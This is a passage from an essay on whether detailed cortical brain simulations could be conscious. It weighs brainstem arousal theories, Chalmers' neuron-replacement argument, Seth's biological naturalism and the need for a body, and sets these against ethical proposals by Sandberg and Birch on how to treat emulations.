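Early evidence from brain scans was mixed. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) studied two children and found that activity in the isolated hemisphere resembled that of patients in a minimally conscious state. A larger study found that the isolated hemisphere still had its main networks and suggested that it might be an island of awareness, though the same networks can persist in coma and under anaesthesia.

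In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (2025), Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, including Bayne, Seth and Massimini, analysed electrical activity instead. They used recordings from ten awake children, made with 19 scalp electrodes before surgery and again 7 to 35 months after it. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and the back part of one in the other three.

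One of their measures was the spectral exponent, which describes how quickly the power of brain activity falls as its frequency rises. It is the slope $\beta$ in

$$\log P(f)=a+\beta\log f$$

where $P(f)$ is the power at frequency $f$ and $a$ is a constant. If $\beta$ is −2, activity at 10 cycles per second has a hundredth of the power of activity at one cycle per second. If $\beta$ is −3, it has a thousandth. The slope is steeper in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics than in waking.

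After surgery, slow waves of fewer than two cycles per second became stronger in the disconnected cortex of all ten children, and the slope became steeper. It matched the slope recorded during the deeper stages of non-REM sleep in 44 children without neurological problems. The opposite hemisphere stayed in a waking state, even though it had also lost its connections to the disconnected cortex. This suggests that the slow waves arose mainly because the cortex had lost input from below.

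The isolated cortex's activity only partly matched sleep. It produced no sleep spindles, which depend on the thalamus, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than those of ordinary sleep. The cortex was also diseased, and its activity had been somewhat slow even before surgery. Scalp electrodes could have missed small areas with more wakeful activity.

Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. Their caution seems right, because slow waves do not guarantee unconsciousness. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, can be awake and conscious despite strong slow waves, and people woken from non-REM sleep sometimes report dreams.

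The study shows what human cortex tends to do without the rest of the brain, but it is compatible with both claims about the brainstem. On the arousal claim, the isolated cortex is unconscious because nothing wakes it, whereas the feeling claim implies that it would be unconscious even if something did. Bayne and colleagues suggest that electrical or chemical stimulation might restore more wakeful activity in isolated cortex. A high score on PCI, the complexity index described earlier, would then show that the cortex had regained the complexity typical of a conscious brain. A defender of the feeling claim could still object that researchers have validated the index only on people with a brainstem.

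### Arousal or only excitability?

The simulations already resemble the experiment that Bayne and colleagues propose. Living cortex starts producing slow waves when cut off from the rest of the brain, but low calcium and artificial excitation keep the Blue Brain models firing irregularly.

Experiments on slabs of living cortex show how much difference the excitation makes. A slab about 10 by 6 millimetres, left in place but cut off from the surrounding tissue, became active only once every 10 to 30 seconds. A slab several times as wide produced slow waves about once a second. The simulated 2015 column is far smaller than either, yet it bursts once a second at high calcium because the modellers keep injecting current into every cell.

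The fluctuating conductance in the somatosensory model makes the column excitable, but this is only part of what arousal does. In an awake animal, neuromodulators can also strengthen some signals relative to others, which the conductance cannot do. The calcium setting in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* is closer to real arousal because it reproduces one chemical difference between waking and sleep.

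Both settings stay fixed, but this may not be a serious problem for the arousal claim, because the published simulations mostly cover seconds or minutes, and an animal's arousal can be fairly steady for that long. A constant drive could be enough if it affected the cortical cells in the right way. The models of acetylcholine described earlier are a step towards simulating those effects.

Solms thinks arousal adjusts how much confidence the brain places in particular predictions, according to which need matters most and whether the current action is meeting it. On his theory, a constant drive could not replace arousal. Noise can make every cell in a population more likely to fire, but it cannot do so in response to a need.

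### What a modelled brainstem would have to exchange

Anyone adding a brainstem to one of these models would have to build very different things depending on which claim they accepted.

| Signal | If the brainstem only arouses the cortex | If it generates feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromodulators sent to the cortex | Needed, but could follow a prepared schedule | Needed, and must depend on the system's needs |
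| Signals sent to the higher-order thalamus | Needed only if the thalamus is part of the process | Needed, on Merker's account |
| Layer 5 output received from the cortex | Not needed | Needed for cortical contents to become conscious |
| The state of several competing needs | Not needed | Needed |
| Commands for action, and news of their effects | Not needed | Needed |

The requirements in the second column are much harder to meet. In *Conversation with Mark Solms and Chris Fields #4*, Michael Levin asks Solms whether the parabrachial nuclei would keep their special status if someone removed them and kept them alive in a dish. Solms answers that they would lose their function outside the loop that links them to the periaqueductal gray and the rest of the brain. By the same reasoning, an accurate model of a few brainstem nuclei would not make a simulated cortex conscious just by sending it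 signals. The needs would also have to belong to something, which raises the question of the body.

If a modeller built the whole loop, the cortex might no longer be the most important part. Merker thinks an upper brainstem can be conscious without a cortex, so on his theory the simulated brainstem might be conscious by itself, and the millions of simulated cortical neurons would make its experience richer.

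### Verdicts on the four test systems

The arousal claim can rule out consciousness in a system that is not aroused. Deciding whether an aroused system is conscious requires a theory of the cortex, because the arousal claim does not explain what makes an awake cortex conscious.

| Test system | Arousal claim | Feeling claim |
|---|---|---|
| The 2015 column | Ruled out while it bursts as if asleep; otherwise undetermined | Ruled out |
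| The somatosensory model | Undetermined: it fires like waking cortex but lacks the chemistry of waking | Ruled out |
| The 2025 mouse cortex | Undetermined: the published summary does not describe what drives it | Ruled out |
| The ideal cortical simulation | Undetermined: with the right chemical input, the missing brainstem is no objection | Ruled out |

Only the ideal simulation separates the two claims cleanly. Suppose its modellers replayed every change in neuromodulators from a frightened mouse. The simulated cortical cells would respond as the mouse's did, and a theorist who accepts the arousal claim could regard the simulation as fully awake. Panksepp, Merker and Solms would have to say that the fear arose in the part of the mouse's brain that the modellers left out.

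## Whether a simulation can have what it simulates, and whether it needs a body

Modellers could answer every objection about missing brain parts by simulating those parts too. The result would still be software, and some philosophers and neuroscientists think software cannot have experiences, whatever it models. Others think experience comes from regulating a body, which a simulated brain does not have unless someone adds one.

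### Replacing neurons one at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1995) gave the best-known argument that a brain's material does not matter to consciousness. He defends a principle of organisational invariance, under which any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experience. A functional organisation consists of a set of parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside input. Chalmers thinks a description of the brain at the level of neurons is probably fine-grained enough.

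The argument assumes the opposite and looks for an absurd consequence. Applied to the cortex, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a person with a living cortex is conscious, but would not be if a perfect simulation replaced the cortex.
2. A surgeon replaces one cortical neuron with a simulated one. Sensors turn the signals that reach it into numbers, a computer calculates the response, and other devices turn the result back into electrical and chemical signals. The neighbouring cells receive exactly what they would have received before.
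3. The surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two simulated cells can now exchange numbers directly, without converters between them.
4. The surgeon continues until the whole cortex is simulated and converters remain only where it meets the rest of the brain. The person talks and acts normally throughout.
5. By assumption, the person's experience has gone by the end. Either it vanished all at once when a single neuron changed, or it faded.

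Chalmers rejects the sudden disappearance because it would require a jump in the laws of nature at some arbitrary point. If experience faded instead, it would be faint in a person halfway through the series, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only a tepid pink. He complains about noise that he barely hears. Joe reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers thinks it far more plausible that Joe's experience never faded.

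The philosopher John Searle had suggested that the patient might instead notice the loss with horror while hearing their own voice calmly describe a red object. Chalmers answers that a horrified thought would need some physical process to underlie it, but every process in the patient's brain is the same as before.

In a second version, a switch transfers control of a small part of the brain from a living circuit to a simulated one and back. If the circuits produced different experiences, a person staring at an apple might see it change from red to blue and back without noticing any change. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading.

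He says the argument makes its conclusion plausible but does not prove it. He also predicts that a person with such a switch would report no change, and thinks this report would be hard to dispute. Eric Schwitzgebel disputes it on the grounds that anyone who doubts that silicon can be conscious has no reason to trust what the partly silicon person reports. He calls this the audience problem (summarised at downes.ca). It is a good objection to using the report as evidence, but a weaker one to the main argument, which depends on how strange it would be for a rational person to be so mistaken. Mogensen, in *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, offers a different reply, which requires conscious brain activity to have a particular holistic structure. He considers this requirement the reply's greatest weakness.

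### What the argument leaves open about a cortex alone

Chalmers keeps the system connected to a body at every step, so the patient ends up with a simulated cortex and a living thalamus, brainstem and body. If the argument works, this patient is as conscious as before. But the argument does not show that the simulated cortex would be conscious if the surgeon disconnected it, because disconnecting it changes the organisation.

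The series could instead start with a living cortex kept active in isolation. Replacing its cells one by one would lead to the ideal cortical simulation, which would then have whatever experiences the living cortex had, possibly none. The principle can show that two systems are either both conscious or both not conscious, but it can't show which.

The argument is also weaker for rodents than for people. Chalmers claims only that a rational being with the right concepts can judge its own experience fairly well. A rat probably makes no such judgements, so if its experience faded, it would not be mistaken about it. Someone who accepts the argument for people has to extend it to rats by analogy. That seems reasonable, since it would be odd if silicon could support a person's experience but not a rat's.

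No existing model meets the argument's conditions. Chalmers would replace glia too if they play a part in the brain's processing, but the detailed cortical models leave them out. Many of the models' cells are composites with estimated values, so a rat that received them would probably start to behave differently. The simulated cells would also lag behind their living neighbours, because Fugaku runs the mouse cortex more slowly than real time. Chalmers deals with slow systems by imagining a slowed-down original, and thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone changed the kind of experience.

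### A replay that injects no current

*Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) challenges the idea that organisation is enough for consciousness. It develops the thought experiment described earlier, in which Gidon, Aru and Larkum force neurons to repeat a recording of their own activity. The researchers simulated a light sensor, two input nodes and five cortical neurons. Green light turned on both nodes and made all five neurons fire. Red or blue light turned on one node, and only one neuron fired.

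The researchers recorded every neuron's voltage under green light. They then attached a simulated voltage clamp to each neuron. Each clamp compared the neuron's voltage with the recording and injected current only to correct a difference. Under red light, the clamps supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. Under green light, the voltages already matched the recording, so the clamps injected nothing. The network ran as it would have without the clamps, but it could no longer have responded differently to another colour.

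Suppose consciousness depends on computation, and a computation includes what the system would do with other inputs. Then switching on the clamps should change the experience without changing the activity. The researchers see this as a paradox and a reason to doubt that computation produces consciousness.

A functionalist could reply that an idle clamp is outside the system and leaves the neurons' own rules intact. Similarly, a guard who would stop a walker from turning left does not affect how the walker decides to turn right. The reply is plausible, but it requires functionalists to draw a principled boundary between the system and its surroundings.

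A recording of thalamic spikes would not have the same effect on the ideal cortical simulation. It would fix the input, but the cortical cells could still respond to that input and to one another.

### Storms, calculators and causal powers

In *Can computers think?*, Searle attacks "strong AI", the view that the mind is a computer program and the brain is one of many machines that could run it. On that view, he says, a computer made of old beer cans and powered by windmills would have a mind if it ran the right program. Like Koch, he draws a comparison with the weather, and sees no more reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious than to expect a simulated storm to make anyone wet.

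The usual reply, found in the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, is that a simulated calculator really adds numbers, so the comparison assumes what is in dispute.

Searle believes that brains cause consciousness through their biology, much as stomachs digest food. He allows that some other material might have the same causal powers, but thinks that running a program can never provide them. A more detailed simulation would not help, because it would only be a more accurate description of the brain. Searle leaves neuroscience to find out which features of neurons have these powers, so his argument gives no way to check whether a particular machine has them.

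### Metabolism and the activity of living cells

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith makes a more specific argument in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), starting from the chemical activity by which a cell maintains itself. This activity takes place at the scale of nanometres, in water, where molecules constantly move and collide at random, and cells make use of that motion. Engineers, by contrast, design computer chips so that random motion does not affect the result. In later work he stresses that brain activity includes slow rhythms and electric fields as well as signals from cell to cell. He suspects that a machine whose activity resembled the brain's closely enough would have to be physically much like a brain.

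Greater detail could supply some of this. The voltage equation of the 2015 column has no term for electric fields outside the cell, but a modeller could add one. Chalmers could accept the addition, since anything that changes how neurons affect one another is part of their functional organisation. Metabolism is different because calculating a neuron's energy supply does not keep anything alive. The electro-metabolic model mentioned earlier already does this calculation, and its processors still draw power from the mains if the simulated supply fails.

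The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, a view he calls a form of biological naturalism. He thinks artificial consciousness is unlikely along current lines of development but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more brain-like or life-like. Detailed cortical simulations are more brain-like than other software but no more alive. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* presents another of Seth's points, that a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism because some neurons interact with it. Including metabolism would improve the model but would not make the computer a living organism.

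Critics question whether only living things can be conscious. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers Seth's approach indispensable for a balanced science of AI consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. *Steam-engine naturalism* objects to Seth's use of general theories of prediction and self-regulation to rule out conscious machines. These objections are serious because a theory that explains consciousness by self-regulation needs a further reason to exclude machines that regulate themselves.

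Milinkovic and Aru's biological computationalism, introduced in the discussion of layer 5 cells, does not require life as such for consciousness. New Savanna (2025) lists the theory's main reasons for tying the brain's computation to its material. Spikes are discrete events within continuous chemical and electrical fields. Processes at different scales depend on one another, so no level works as a self-contained program. Energy limits also shape how the brain learns and passes on information.

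A digital simulation calculates continuous voltages in discrete steps, however small, and it is not obvious why this should matter. Nolte and colleagues showed that a single extra spike eventually changes the activity of the whole 2015 column, so rounding errors could do the same. But the random release of transmitter already makes every run different, and a brain has to work despite such differences. Milinkovic and Aru would need to show that continuous change does something for consciousness that an extremely close approximation cannot.

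Their condition concerns the machine that runs the model. Research in Estonia (2026) describes it as a move from finding the right program to finding "the right kind of computing matter". Milinkovic told The Brighter Side of News (*Scientists rethink consciousness in the age of intelligent machines*) that experimental devices that compute with ions and fluids are closer to biology than current AI is. A cortical model built from such devices might meet the condition even though the same model on Fugaku would not. Integrated information theory also treats the hardware as decisive, but because of how its parts affect one another rather than its chemistry.

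### A body to regulate

Seth and others connect life to experience through prediction. On this account, the brain does not simply receive signals from the body. It constantly predicts them and combines each prediction with the incoming signal, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. In the simplest case, the estimate is

$$\hat x=\frac{\pi_p\,\mu+\pi_s\,s}{\pi_p+\pi_s}$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted value, $s$ is the value the signal indicates, and $\pi_p$ and $\pi_s$ are the reliability of each. Suppose the brain predicts a body temperature of 37°C, the signal indicates 36°C, and the signal is three times as reliable as the prediction. The estimate is then 36.25°C.

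If the brain makes a wrong prediction about a coffee cup, it can change the prediction. It cannot do this with body temperature, because an animal that just learned to expect a temperature of 30°C would die. The brain has to make the prediction come true by getting the animal to shiver or find somewhere warm. According to Seth, emotions and the basic feeling of being alive come from this kind of regulation, and experiences of the outside world build on it.

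The theory explains why feelings are good or bad, which a theory based only on vision cannot easily do. The evidence that the body is constitutive of consciousness is weaker. People with a complete spinal cord injury high in the neck lose most sensation from the body but remain conscious. Their organs still affect the brain through the vagus nerve and the blood, however, so these cases do not rule out that consciousness depends on some connection to the body.

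Supporters of such theories differ on whether a simulated body would be enough. Solms seems able to accept one, since he regards an artificial system with competing needs as the decisive test of his theory. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers should build robots from soft, easily damaged materials, so that their artificial bodies face real physical risks. Seth is stricter because he thinks the regulation extends down to the metabolism of individual cells. According to Meditations on Digital Minds' *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, he leaves room for artificial consciousness in systems that are "in some relevant sense alive". A virtual body with a falling energy score would probably not qualify.

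To have a body, a cortex-only simulation would also need much of the rest of the brain. Signals from the organs reach the cortex mainly through the brainstem and thalamus, and the brainstem and hypothalamus control breathing, blood pressure and temperature. The two Blue Brain models also do not include the insula, the cortical area most closely associated with the body's internal state.

### Simulated nervous systems with virtual bodies

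Most of the simulated nervous systems that researchers have connected to bodies are those of much smaller animals. The OpenWorm project set out to simulate the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and use them to control a body. *What it's like to be a worm* describes the project as still unfinished after 15 years. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in AI*, someone loaded a version of the worm's nervous system into a Lego robot, which then moved in a worm-like way.

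In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues connected detailed models of 136 worm neurons to a soft virtual body with muscles, in a simulated fluid. The body's movements changed what the neurons sensed, and the worm zigzagged towards food as real worms do. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a realistic virtual body of a fruit fly that walks and flies, controlled by trained artificial neural networks rather than a simulation of the fly's brain. Both projects model movement, but neither includes a body whose survival depends on the nervous system, as Seth or Solms asks for.

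An older and much cruder model, Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild (2003), came closer in this respect. It simulated a baby with bodily needs such as hunger. Anders Sandberg, who has written on the ethics of brain simulation, notes on his blog, aleph.se, that each of its brain regions had only 21 neurons. He compares it with a 2009 cortical simulation that had 22 million neurons and produced realistic rhythms but represented only "a generic piece of cortex". He worries more about CyberChild, because its many connected regions make it more meaningful as an organism. If feeling comes from regulating a body, he is right that the number of neurons is a poor guide to risk.

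| What consciousness requires | The three existing cortical models | The ideal cortical simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The right functional organisation | Undetermined: none duplicates a real piece of cortex | Has the same status as a living cortex with the same input |
| A living system | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| The brain's continuous, energy-limited physical dynamics | Ruled out on a digital computer | Ruled out on a digital computer; undetermined on other hardware |
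| Regulation of a body, real or simulated | Ruled out | Ruled out unless someone adds a body and the brain parts that regulate it |

### Treating a simulation like the original

Modellers have to decide what they may do to a simulation before anyone settles these disputes. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals. As BioEdge reports, he thinks researchers should assume that an emulation may have any mental property its original has, and give it the same consideration. Under this principle, pinching an emulated rat's tail requires justification if pinching a real rat's tail does. He told Ars Technica (*If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*) that contrary evidence could override the assumption. He also suggested that researchers could leave out the signals that correspond to pain, which would work better than any real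 painkiller.

Sandberg uses "emulation" to mean a copy of a particular brain that is accurate enough to have essentially the same internal causal structure, according to Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014). The 2015 column is not an emulation in this sense, because it combines data from many rats. If the rule applies to it at all, the column should be compared with a living slice of cortex, not with a rat. Laboratories protect the animals the slices come from, but they do not treat a slice as something that might suffer.

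The ideal cortical simulation is harder to classify, because no animal has only a cortex. One could compare it with an isolated cortex, whose status is unknown, or with a severely brain-damaged animal. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that flawed scans might produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of". Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* reports a similar worry from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who expects that the first conscious machines could have serious deficits and suffer from them, with nobody to represent them on an ethics committee. These concerns support the more cautious comparison, with a brain-damaged animal, for a whole cortex, but hardly for a single column.

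### Sentience candidates

In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) offers a rule that depends less on resemblance to an original. He defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, which is narrower than consciousness in general. He calls a system a sentience candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. Anyone whose decisions could cause a candidate to suffer must then consider what precautions would be proportionate. A system that falls short can be an investigation priority if further research might show that it is a candidate.

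This test is stricter than the candidate-subject test applied to the four test systems, because Birch also requires positive evidence. For example, he sets aside integrated information theory's broadest claims because he thinks the evidence does not support them.

Birch warns that language models can imitate signs of feeling that they have learned from human text. He thinks this problem does not arise for a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an animal brain, so observers could take its signs of sentience at face value. This does not help in assessing a cortex that has no behaviour.

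His closest analogy for such a cortex is a brain organoid, a piece of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* (Birch, 2024) proposes a "brainstem rule", under which an organoid becomes a sentience candidate, even without a body, if it has a working brainstem or an artificial equivalent that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. This condition is sufficient, so an organoid without a brainstem could still qualify in some other way, although Birch sees reasons for scepticism about current organoids.

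By analogy, the cortical simulations do not meet the brainstem rule, because their noise and calcium settings do not regulate anything. A modeller could easily add a timer that switched the settings between sleep and waking every few minutes, but it would not be an artificial brainstem. It would imitate the cycle but not the needs and choices that Merker and Solms consider essential, and Birch bases the rule on their theories.

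*Neural organoids* argues for a higher threshold, with restrictions only when evidence indicates a non-trivial chance that a type of organoid can have good or bad experiences. Current cortical organoids have no pain receptors and do not combine information from different senses. The same is true of the 2015 column and the somatosensory model, so none of these would face restrictions under this proposal.

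### When a run starts to burst

Sandberg told Ars Technica that the counterpart of an epileptic seizure would suggest that an emulation was probably not conscious, although he added that this was "getting closer to something that might be worrisome". Network-wide bursting is such a counterpart, so a simulation that bursts from start to finish would give little cause for concern. If a run began with waking-like activity and then started to burst, the concern would be about the period before the bursting, so stopping the run at the first burst would be too late.

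Birch discusses bursts of activity in organoids as an early warning. In 2019 Cleber Trujillo and colleagues grew cortical organoids for ten months. The organoids alternated between long silences and short synchronised bursts. Over time the bursts became stronger and more frequent, and the gaps between them became less regular. A statistical model trained on the brain waves of premature babies could estimate the age of the older organoids better than chance.

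The two positions are compatible, because Birch is worried about a pattern of development that resembles a baby's. The 2015 column also bursts, but its bursts are not evidence of sentience, because the column does not develop and the bursts appear or disappear when the modellers change the calcium level.

In *To Simulate or Not to Simulate* (2014), Dudai and Evers ask what a brain simulation means and what researchers should expect it to achieve, but they don't propose a rule. Uppsala University's *Brain simulation raises questions* reports that they also ask whether anyone can simulate a brain separately from its body. The Ethics Blog (2014) notes that several of their questions also apply to simulations of more limited brain functions.

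The purpose of a model of part of the brain determines which omissions matter. A column without a body may be adequate for studying how inhibition spreads but not for studying pain. The purpose also determines how to interpret bursting, which is a fault in a model of waking cortex but the intended result in a model of epilepsy. Realistic seizures would show that the epilepsy model was accurate, and under Sandberg's principle, the more accurately a model copies a brain, the stronger the case for protecting it between seizures.
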